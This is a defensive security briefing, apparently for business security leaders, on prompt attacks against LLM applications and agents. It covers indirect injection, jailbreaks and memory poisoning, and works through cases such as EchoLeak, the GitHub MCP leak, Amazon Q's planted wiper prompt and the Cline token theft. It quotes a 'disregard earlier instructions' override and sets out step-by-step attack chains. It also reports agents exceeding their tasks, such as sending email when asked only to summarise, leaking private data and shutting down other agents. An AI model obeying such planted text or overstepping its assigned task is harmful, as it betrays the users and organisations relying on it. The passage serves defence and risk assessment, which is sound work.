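# Prompt attacks on business AI systems: what security leaders need to know to prevent, detect and respond

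## What is a prompt attack, and why is it hard to fix?

A prompt attack is any attempt to make an AI system misbehave through the text, images or files it is given to process. The systems at risk run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Businesses use them to answer customers, summarise documents and screen job applications, and increasingly to carry out tasks in other software. Ordinary sentences that reach the model can be enough for an attack, without malware or a stolen password, because the model takes its instructions in plain language, just like the language of the emails, web pages and CVs it works on.

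### What the model receives

Someone who uses a business AI application sees a box to type in and an answer. The model receives a good deal more than what that person typed. For every request, the application's software assembles a context, which is all the text the model has before it when it answers. The fullest case is an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, often over several steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe a typical agent's working cycle, which runs roughly like this:

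1. The software starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which go to the model with each request.
2. It adds the user's request.
3. In many applications it then searches a store of documents and pastes in the passages that look relevant.
4. The model produces a tool call, a request that software carry out an action such as searching a mailbox or sending a payment.
5. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the context: the email it found, say, or the text of a web page.
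6. The model runs again on the longer context, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

A simple chatbot goes through only the first two or three steps before it answers.

These pieces come from sources the business trusts to very different degrees. Wang and colleagues count the system prompt and the user's request as trusted. They count tool results as untrusted, since the company doesn't control what a stranger writes in an email. Documents from the company's own store fall in between.

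A conventional program would take the developer's instructions and outside text, such as emails, through separate channels. An AI application joins them into one text, with markers in between, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model processes the tokens as one sequence and repeatedly calculates which token should come next. Every token passes through the same "attention" mechanism, which determines how strongly each piece of text bears on the others. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out that this mechanism has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so a line from a stranger's email can affect the output just as the developer's own line can.

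### The CV with hidden text

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, gives a short example of what follows from this. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote it.

A recruitment system is instructed to score CVs against the employer's requirements. A candidate writes a normal CV, adds one line telling the system to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and uploads the file in the usual way. The added line might be in white type on the white page.

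The recruitment software extracts the CV's text, usually keeping the words but not their colours, so the hidden line looks like any other. The software adds the CV to the developer's instruction and sends both to the model, which therefore receives two instructions, one to score the CV and one to approve it. Nothing in the model's design marks the first as the employer's and the second as the candidate's. The model continues the text in whatever way its training makes most likely, which is sometimes an approval. The software records that approval as the result of the scoring, and a recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary-looking CV and a recommendation to interview.

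The candidate uses white type only to hide the line from the recruiter, and visible text would have the same effect on the model. David C attributes the vulnerability to application developers combining their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then treating the response as if a firm boundary had separated the two.

### Who the attacker is

The CV is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in content that the system will later read. The attacker is an outsider who may have no account on the system, and the user is usually a victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways to deliver the instructions. An attacker can leave them on a web page for a search to retrieve, or email them to someone whose assistant processes the inbox. An attacker can also slip them into text that people copy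 from a website and paste into a chatbot, in which case the user is still the victim despite having entered the instructions.

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. A customer, employee or anonymous visitor types instructions meant to override the developer's. One common aim is to read the system prompt. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) used this kind of attack to reveal the instructions in a translation prompt. A more serious aim is to reach data or functions that the application can use but the user should not.

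A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model break its provider's safety rules, such as the rule against helping with weapons. Here too the attacker is normally the user, but the rules belong to the company that made the model, and much of the repair falls to that company. Sources define the word differently. *LLM01*, an early entry in the risk list of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. OWASP's later *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection and notes that people often use the terms interchangeably. The trade publication SC Media dates the narrower view to 2023 and the broader one to 2025. The definition matters when buying software, because a supplier who promises resistance to jailbreaks may have tested only what users type and not what arrives by email.

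Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in an agent's stored memory or knowledge base so that it takes effect in later sessions. The attacker can be anyone able to get text into the store, whether an outsider whose document the agent summarised or an insider with editing rights. The delay helps the attacker. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) explains that a malicious rule from an untrusted source can later return from memory as trusted guidance, because its origin is no longer visible. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a research case in which an outsider persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" in a document the outsider could still edit, and to link to it from the agent's memory file. Hostile instructions were later added to the document, and the agent then tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and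 send unauthorised emails.

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which text submitted for translation made GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, ignore its instructions. The next day Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with an old attack on databases. The phrase had already appeared in a tweet that May, the same month the security company Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI. Most people pictured a user typing the attack into a chatbot until February 2023, when Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chat and other systems. According to the OECD, the US standards institute NIST now separates direct from indirect prompt injection in its taxonomy of attacks.

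### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack that exploits SQL, the language applications use to query databases. Many security teams assume that the two are the same problem with a similar fix. David C wrote his post because he kept encountering that assumption among colleagues, and he calls the comparison dangerous.

The resemblance is real up to a point. Suppose a web page asks for a username and the application builds its database command by gluing whatever the visitor typed into the middle:

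`select * from users where username = '[whatever the visitor typed]'`

A normal name causes no trouble, but a visitor can type a quotation mark followed by a command. The database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest. In Willison's example, the command deletes the whole table of users. As with the CV, an outsider supplied data and the system carried it out as an instruction.

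Developers fix this with a parameterised query. The command goes to the database with a gap in it:

`select * from users where username = ?`

The username is sent separately from the command. The database determines what to do from the command alone and uses the username only as a value to compare with stored usernames. If an attacker enters a command as the username, the database now searches for a user with that name. Because this separation holds for every possible input, nobody has to recognise or anticipate the attack.

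In 2022, Willison hoped language models could have the same separation, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model already accepted an "instruction" and an "input" separately, but attacks placed in the input still worked. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought the two-slot solution would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with the current design of language models.

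Prompt attacks are hard to fix because a language model has no internal division between instructions and data. A database executes instructions and stores or compares data, so the two can be kept apart. Inside a language model, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Whether it summarises a paragraph or obeys it, the model is continuing the text.

Developers label the parts of a context. Tags mark one stretch as the user's words and another as the result of a tool, and providers train their models to give the user's words more authority. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) suggest in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that this is because models judge where text comes from by how it sounds. They built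 "probes", small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which source the model is treating a piece of text as coming from. Then they took text that users had written in real conversations and put it under the tag for tool results. If the models had relied on the tags, the probes' estimate that the text came from a user should have dropped to about zero, but across four models it stayed between 76 and 88 per cent.

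The probe readings also correlated with how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues kept the malicious command the same and varied the wording around it. The success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probes found the least resemblance to a user's words to 70 per cent where they found the most. The probed models were mid-sized, and the largest commercial models may be better at keeping sources apart. They certainly resist crude attempts better than GPT-3 did. But a model can resist attacks because it was trained on similar ones, and that kind of resistance is weakest against wording nobody has tried before.

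### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be". Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) go further in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, where they claim a mathematical proof that perfect prevention is impossible inside current architectures. Their result depends on stated assumptions and does not cover systems where separate software decides which actions to allow.

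A second difficulty would remain even with better labels. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) dispute the view of prompt injection as "instructions hidden in data". They describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email may contain no suspicious command, but the agent cannot tell from the text whether the department head really did approve the refund. It would refuse legitimate refunds if it ignored all such claims, and pay fraudulent ones if it accepted them all.

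Legitimate work also involves following instructions in documents. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing an instruction to send the completed report to a certain address. An agent asked to summarize the document should mention the instruction but not follow it, while an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions should send the report. The wording is the same in both cases, so it is impossible to distinguish an attack from a legitimate request by inspecting the document alone.

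Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue from cases like these that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some genuine requests. They call the argument informal, and it is strongest where the agent cannot check a claim. A company that keeps approvals in a finance system can look up the refund there. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also accept that separating instructions from data makes sense for simple uses. The recruitment system is one of these, because it never has a good reason to follow instructions in a CV.

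Their experiments show that a model can go beyond its task even without a clever attack. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, a mailbox tool and a user who had asked it only to read and summarise. It sent a reply in 54 per cent of cases when the email contained a false claim of authorisation, and in 50 per cent when it did not. The false claim made little difference because the model often went beyond the user's request without it. The rate for newer models may well be lower.

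For these reasons, David C suggests dropping the comparison with code injection and thinking about a "confused deputy" instead. Security engineers use that term for a privileged program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. A human equivalent would be a records clerk with keys to every cabinet who hands over a file because the caller sounded like a manager. Developers can fix a confused deputy in conventional software, for instance by making the program check whose authority it is acting on before it uses its own. A language model can't reliably make that check from the text it receives, so David C calls it "inherently confusable".

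A business that thinks of prompt injection as a confusable deputy, rather than a bug, will manage the risk instead of waiting for a patch. It will reduce the chance of an attack succeeding, limit what a successful attack can do, and then decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is what remains after those controls. David C adds that if a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, the system may not be a good use for an LLM.

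He also worries about timing. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become central to many websites but most of those sites hadn't yet protected themselves. Even though SQL injection had a complete cure, it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. David C now describes the attack as rare on websites, although the security company Malwarebytes notes that it still turns up 27 years after it was first documented in 1998.

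### What the system can reach

The impact of a prompt attack depends mostly on what the AI system can access. David C's rule is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the system's tools.

The first example is a chatbot that can only answer questions from a company's public product pages. A user who overrides its instructions gets odd answers in their own window, and perhaps a copy of the system prompt or an embarrassing screenshot. An outsider who manages to alter one of the product pages can do more harm by making the chatbot give other customers false information or a link to a fraudulent site. Greshake and colleagues warned that people might trust such an answer more than a phishing email, but the attacker still has to persuade someone to act on it.

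If an agent can read and send an employee's email, anyone who knows the employee's address can put text into its context. Suppose a stranger sends a message containing instructions to find recent contracts and forward them, and the employee asks the agent to summarize the morning's mail. The software adds the stranger's message to the context with the others. If the model follows the planted instructions, it produces a tool call to search the mailbox, and the software runs the search with the employee's own permissions. The contracts go into the context, and the next tool call sends them to the stranger. The stranger doesn't have to persuade any person, and to the mail server this looks like a message with attachments sent from an employee's account through an approved application.

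The same agent can also pass the attack on. Greshake and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a planted prompt could spread through a mail system like a computer worm, because the assistant that receives it can also send it to everyone in the address book.

If the agent can no longer send anything, the model is just as easy to fool and the same message can still distort the summary, but the stranger loses the easiest way to get the contracts out. Although the employee asked only for a summary, the stranger could use all of the agent's permissions. A risk assessment therefore has to start from those permissions rather than from the tasks people usually give the agent.

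## What have prompt attacks done to business systems so far?

Researchers have shown several times that a prompt attack can take confidential data out of widely used business software. There is much less public evidence of harm to customers. Six cases from May 2025 to December 2026 roughly show the range. EchoLeak, GeminiJack and the GitHub case were researchers' demonstrations with no known victim. An intruder put a destructive prompt into Amazon's coding assistant, and customers installed the altered version, but the prompt failed to run. The attack on Cline put unwanted software on developers' computers. At Alibaba Cloud, the instructions came from the cloud provider itself, which said it was trying to catch abuse of its service. Breaches at suppliers that exposed stored prompts, and agents that misbehave without any attacker, are different problems.

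Headlines often don't distinguish demonstrations from attacks. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* calls the exploit it describes the first "real-world" one of its kind. That is fair in that businesses were using the product, but the only people known to have carried out the exploit are the researchers who found it.

### Three thefts that researchers demonstrated

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, can search an organisation's mail and files to answer an employee's question. Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, found that an outsider could exploit this search ability with a single email, and named the attack EchoLeak.

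The outsider controlled only the text of the email and needed no account at the victim's company. Once Copilot had pulled the email into its context, the planted instructions could make the model take private data from elsewhere in the context and write it into the address of a link to the outsider's server. When a person or program requests that address, the server logs the request, including the data. Willison (2025) had already seen this trick in a dozen products, and in the version he describes, the victim clicks the link. EchoLeak needed no click, because software often requests an address by itself, as a browser does when it loads a picture.

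Microsoft's defences against this included a classifier trained to recognise injected instructions and a filter that removed suspicious links from Copilot's answers. Each covered one step of the attack. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as a chain of bypasses, in which the researchers got past each defence in turn.

Aim Labs reported the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), and the researchers published on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It affected Copilot's default configuration, so customers could be exposed without changing any settings. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious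 use, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* included Microsoft's statement that attackers had not accessed customers' sensitive data.

GeminiJack worked in a similar way against Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI assistant tools for companies. The tools can search Gmail, Calendar, Docs and other Google Workspace content. Researchers at Noma Security found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*.

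The attacker had to get one item into the company's Google account, such as a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email. It could stay there until an employee ran a routine search that brought it up. Gemini then followed the instructions in the item, searched the company's other material and sent what it found to an outside server. The employee saw the search results and never had to open the attacker's item. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* lists emails, calendars and documents as the data at risk, but the published accounts name no company that lost anything.

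Noma called the flaw an architectural weakness. Google responded by separating Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, its platform for building AI search tools, which closed the route Noma had found. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* summarises a report on the change by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit. Any assistant that puts a stranger's calendar invitation and the company's contracts into the same context could still have another such route.

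The GitHub case is the easiest to follow because everything happened on pages a person can read. GitHub hosts software projects in "repositories", which can be public or private. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools, and GitHub provides an MCP server, software that lets an agent work in a user's repositories. For *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published on 26 May 2025, two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones.

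Anyone with a GitHub account can file an "issue", meaning a bug report or a request, on a public repository. The researchers filed one with instructions in it. Then, acting as the repository's owner, they asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the owner's private repositories and published it on the public repository in a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Anyone on the internet could then read the name of a private project and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

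The heise online article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the agent could reach the private repositories because it was working through the user's own account. No part of GitHub's software malfunctioned. Claude Desktop, the application that ran the agent, by default asks the user to confirm each tool call, which could have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs point out that many users choose "always allow" instead and stop watching.

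For the same reason, GitHub could not remove the problem by patching its server. Invariant recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, or limiting it to one repository per session. Invariant sells a product that enforces such rules, but the advice holds without it. In August 2025, GitHub added a check that looks for secrets, such as access tokens, in what agents send to and from public repositories (GitHub, 2025). The check would catch a leaked token but probably would not have caught a salary.

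In all three demonstrations, the attacker wrote text where outsiders are allowed to write, and the assistant could see private material and had a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and expects the same kind of theft in any system that has it.

### Amazon Q: a destructive prompt inside the product

In July 2025, someone put a prompt inside an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers add to the Visual Studio Code editor.

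The person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they proposed a change to the assistant's public source code on 13 July and were then given "admin credentials on a silver platter", according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the failure to an access token in the company's build system that had wider permissions than it should have had. The intruder used the token to add code to the public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

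The added prompt told the assistant to delete the developer's local files and cloud resources, including storage, servers and user accounts, and described this as cleaning up the system, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). A developer's computer often holds credentials for the company's cloud account, so the damage could have spread well beyond one laptop. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that figure covers every version, and it is unclear how many installations received 1.84.0.

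AWS found that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, so it changed no service or customer environment. The intruder's mistake prevented the damage after Amazon's controls on the repository and the release had both failed. AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also told customers to stop using 1.84.0 because existing installations still contained the code.

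That repair addressed how the attacker got in but left the model as easy to fool as before. In October 2025, Amazon published a second bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (AWS, 2025), about flaws that an outside researcher had described. If a developer had a chat open and the assistant accessed a malicious file, text in that file could lead the assistant to run commands without asking for confirmation.

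### Cline: did it begin with a GitHub issue?

The Amazon Q intruder used a badly restricted credential to plant a prompt, while the Cline attacker appears to have stolen a credential by means of a prompt.

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to give a first response to every new issue on their GitHub page. Any GitHub user could file an issue, and the agent was able to run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, worked out how a stranger could get from there to Cline's official releases:

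1. The stranger files an issue and puts instructions in its title. Cline's software pastes the title into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude follows the instructions and installs a package, which runs the stranger's code on the temporary machine that handles the issue.
3. That machine has few permissions of its own, but it shares a cache, a store of reusable files, with the process that builds Cline's nightly release. The stranger's code floods the cache until GitHub discards the genuine files, and then puts altered files in their place.
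4. The nightly process loads the altered files, and they send Cline's publishing tokens to the stranger.
5. With a token, the stranger can publish software under Cline's name.

Khan tested the prompt on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran the planted command in every attempt. He reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach someone, without success. He published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line tool. The next day, an anonymous sender emailed Khan claiming to hold working credentials. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied that it had replaced everything.

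On 17 February someone used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The only change from the previous version was an added line that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The package stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. One machine can download a package more than once, so the headline may overstate how many people were affected.

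It was unclear at first whether the attack began with the text of an issue. By the time he published, Khan had noticed failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February, of the kind a tampered cache would cause. He wrote that the issue-reading agent was the most obvious way in, but he could not be sure. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, then recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. Someone had filed it on 28 January from an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation. Its title contained instructions closely modelled on Khan's tests, which had been publicly visible in his copy of the repository. Five minutes after filing the issue, the same account closed it and changed the title to "user error".

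The script that the attacker's package fetched is gone, so nobody can publicly show every step from the issue to the stolen token. But the timing fits, and Cline's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) attributes the theft to the same route. The reports are reliable enough to treat the case as a real attack that started with a prompt.

Rizwan rates the impact as low, describing OpenClaw as a legitimate program that posed no security risk and saying that nobody accessed user data. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter proving a point, but he objects to the low rating. For anyone assessing risk, Bargury has the stronger argument. The attacker chose to install a harmless program, an AI agent that users had not asked for, but could have used the same token to deliver malware to everyone who updated during those eight hours.

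Cline removed its issue-reading agents and said any replacement would have read-only access and no ability to run commands. It also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and its staff now test that a revoked credential no longer works instead of trusting a management screen. Rizwan said of the original design that giving an AI system command access while it processes strangers' text amounts to giving that access to every GitHub user.

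### Alibaba Cloud: instructions from the supplier

In the December 2026 case, the text came from a company the customer was paying, rather than from a stranger or an intruder as in the other cases.

A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX had an AI agent query his Alibaba Cloud account through the provider's official command-line tool. After about an hour, calls to several services began to fail, and some of the failed calls returned a long block of English text addressed to the agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists the information requested in the text, none of which the queries needed: the computer's login name, the developer's email address for code commits, the public internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's model, task, operating instructions and available tools.

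He sent nothing and started testing. He first checked whether someone had tampered with his copy of the tool or was intercepting the connection. He repeated the requests with a separate program and found a valid certificate for Alibaba's own domain. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *官方 CLI 钓鱼提示词注入？*, he also got the same text with a general-purpose program, as long as the request carried the exact label that identifies the official tool. When he changed the version number in the label, the text disappeared. These checks point to Alibaba's own service as the source of the text, but they come from one person's machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the result.

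On 2 December Alibaba Cloud confirmed that its systems had sent the text. It said that a user's very frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse policy, which blocked the requests and returned a prompt asking about the environment the task was running in. The prompt was meant to distinguish suspicious automated traffic from normal use, and the company said it would use the details only for security. It promised to apply such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop delivering them as prompts.

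A limit on frequent calls does not obviously explain why the developer received the prompt after a single request that carried the tool's label, although his earlier hour of use may have marked his account. The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had sent the data back, and Alibaba has not said whether it received any.

A company may accept Alibaba's explanation and still count the messages as a prompt attack, since they were an attempt to make its agents disclose information it had not agreed to share. The case also shows the limits of trusting a source by name, because the certificate proved that the text came from Alibaba but not that an agent should comply with it.

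### The cases compared

| Case | Text the outside party controlled | What the system could reach | How data or control got out | Known harm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (demonstration, 2025) | An email | Mail and files available to Copilot | Data written into a link to the attacker's server | None known | Microsoft patched its service |
| GeminiJack, Gemini Enterprise (demonstration, 2025) | A shared document, calendar invitation or email | Gmail, Calendar, Docs and other company content | Data sent to an outside server | None known | Google separated two products |
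| GitHub MCP server (demonstration, 2025) | An issue on a public repository | The user's private repositories | A public pull request | None outside the demonstration account | No complete patch; users must restrict access |
| Amazon Q (attack that failed, July 2025) | A prompt inside an official release | Developers' files and cloud resources | None; the aim was deletion | None, according to AWS | New token, new version |
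| Cline (attack that succeeded, January to February 2026) | The title of a GitHub issue | Commands on a build machine and, through a shared cache, publishing tokens | A stolen token, used to publish an altered package | OpenClaw installed without consent; about 4,000 downloads | Agent removed, tokens replaced |
| Alibaba Cloud (supplier's anti-abuse measure, December 2026) | Error messages from its own service | Details of the customer's computer, project and agent | A request to send the details to a given address | No data shown to have left | Alibaba says it will stop using prompts |

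The two intrusions involved ordinary security failures as well as a prompt. Amazon had an over-privileged token, and Cline had an unanswered vulnerability report, a shared cache and a token that nobody had properly revoked. Handling any of these better could have stopped or shortened the attack without changing the language model.

### How common are attacks?

Two large studies from early 2026 counted instructions planted on the public web, but could not show whether any AI system had followed them.

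In April, Google's threat researchers published a study of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. They first searched for phrases typical of known prompt attacks. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged naturally to its page, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were false alarms, because researchers and teachers who write about prompt injection quote examples of it.

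Much of what remained was mild. Some site owners had hidden jokes for AI assistants, or notes on how to summarise the page. Others tried to make assistants recommend their business, or told AI agents to stay away. A small number of pages contained instructions to steal data or to delete the files of anyone whose assistant visited. Google considered the malicious examples crude, and thought most were experiments or pranks by individuals. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

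The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute number, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Three months is also a short period for judging a trend. Google expects attacks to increase in both number and quality because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use agents to lower their costs.

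The scan missed most social media, pages behind a login, and attacks in unfamiliar wording. It also could not cover company mailboxes or shared drives, which were the routes for EchoLeak and GeminiJack. A business worried mainly about an agent that reads email can therefore learn very little from the scan about how often emails containing attacks arrive.

More alarmingly, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had concluded in March from the company's own detection data that attackers were now actively using indirect prompt injection. The team described twelve cases. Several pages tried to make a visiting AI agent spend money, including one that told it to send $5,000 to the attacker's account. Another page sold a dubious product with a fake discount and contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad checker to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed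 case of such an attack working on an ad checker in use.

Unit 42 also sorted its detections by what the attacker wanted. In the largest share, 28.6 per cent, the attacker only wanted the AI system to produce irrelevant output. Attempts to destroy data came second, at 14.2 per cent. Attempts to get past content moderation came third, at 9.5 per cent in the text but 5.5 per cent in the accompanying chart. Unit 42 does not publish how many detections it made or how many pages it examined, so readers cannot calculate how common any of these attacks were among those pages.

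The two teams found some similar attempts but graded them differently. Unit 42 ranks an attempt by the harm it would do if it worked, so a hidden line telling an agent to delete a database counts as critical however clumsy it is. Google also considered whether an attempt was likely to work, and thought the simple deletion attempts it found probably would not. Unit 42's approach is more useful to a security team planning for a badly protected agent, while Google's is more useful for estimating how many competent attackers are active today. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against these attacks, and Google sells AI systems that are exposed to them.

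Smaller observations also show that attempts are real. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found working examples on public websites in April by searching for known phrases. This method can show that attacks exist, but not how common they are. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts, found on its own platform in March, with hidden text meant to mislead the AI models that Cloudflare uses to detect malicious code. AI tools that security teams buy to examine suspicious files are therefore possible targets too.

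The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI and groups them by event. Its entry on Cline, *Incident 1680*, combines five reports about one attack, including Khan's article and Cline's own account, and says that the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection. Counting reports instead of events would turn that one attack into five. The database also includes Invariant's report on its GitHub demonstration, in which the researchers attacked their own account, so anyone using the database to count real attacks has to remove the demonstrations first.

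Catalogues of software flaws have a similar limitation. A CVE records that a product had a weakness, and the number of CVEs mostly reflects how hard researchers look for weaknesses. EchoLeak, for example, has a CVE number and a severity score close to the maximum, but no known victims.

Surveys of executives can show how worried security chiefs are about prompt injection or how exposed their organisations are, but they are no substitute for evidence of actual attacks. For example, in a 2025 survey cited by Help Net Security, 82 per cent of 51 US state and territorial chief information officers said that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Wider use makes more successful attacks possible, but the survey doesn't show that any took place.

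Private incidents are the largest gap in the evidence. Cline had to explain itself because the altered package was public and other companies were watching the registry. A business whose assistant sent a few contracts to an outside server might never notice, and might not disclose it if it did. The small number of confirmed victims is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare, and the available data is too poor to estimate an annual probability for a risk register.

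## Which existing security practices still work, and which do not?

Most established security practices still work against prompt attacks because they limit what software can do even when an attacker has manipulated the model. Some need adapting, since a language model may treat any text it reads as an instruction and may behave differently after a small change. Blocking known phrases and patching one reported prompt are common practices, but they give little protection on their own.

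| Practice | Verdict | What to do differently for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Largely carries over | Record what each system reads and who can write it |
| Least privilege | Largely carries over | Check permission at every action |
| Separate, short-lived credentials | Largely carries over | Keep them out of the model's context |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Largely carries over | Include approved services that outsiders can read |
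| Supplier checks | Largely carries over | Follow the data past the first supplier |
| Threat modelling | Needs adapting | Treat everything the system reads as possible attacker input |
| Change control | Needs adapting | Cover models, prompts and tools, and repeat each test |
| Staff training | Needs adapting | Train the people who connect agents and approve their actions |
| Blocklists of known phrases | Fails alone | Use as one layer among several |
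| Patching one reported prompt | Fails alone | Restrict the access that made the prompt harmful |

### The joint guidance of May 2026

The main official advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The directorate wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency in the US, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

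The agencies want organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, because "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems". They run on ordinary software and networks and face many of the same threats. The team that already handles access, monitoring and incidents would handle them for agents too. An Oxford University report on AI supply chains by GCSCC (2026) also recommends that organisations build on existing practice and adapt it. However, the agencies warn that governance designed for people does not always suit agents, and that security tools and standards for agents are still immature.

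They sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented scenario:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job needs. A procurement agent can reach financial systems, email and contracts, so an attacker who compromises one minor tool connected to it can approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did the work.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way people set the system up. A customer-support agent checks permissions only when it starts, and an attacker exploits an approval that should have lapsed, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
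- Behaviour risks cover agents that act unexpectedly or that someone manipulates. An insider from outside the IT team asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs while it is there. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. One agent makes an error under heavy load, and the next accepts the error as fact.
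- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out what caused an action, for instance because several agents contributed to a payment and each kept only part of the record.

A single prompt attack can fall into several categories. In the Cline case, the planted issue title manipulated the agent's behaviour, the agent's ability to run commands was an excessive privilege, and the shared cache was a structural weakness. The categories are therefore more useful as a checklist for reviewing a system than for sorting incidents.

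The agencies list prompt injection among the behaviour risks but do not rank it against other risks. They write that "agents inherit LLM vulnerabilities" and give the example of a phishing email that causes a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

Their strictest advice is that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An assistant that can read contracts in an employee's mailbox already exceeds that limit. The agencies also give advice on high-impact actions, presumably because they expect many organisations to go beyond the limit. Their document contains dozens of unranked recommendations and reports no measurements of how well they work, so it helps to compare the advice with recent incidents and tests.

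### Inventory and least privilege

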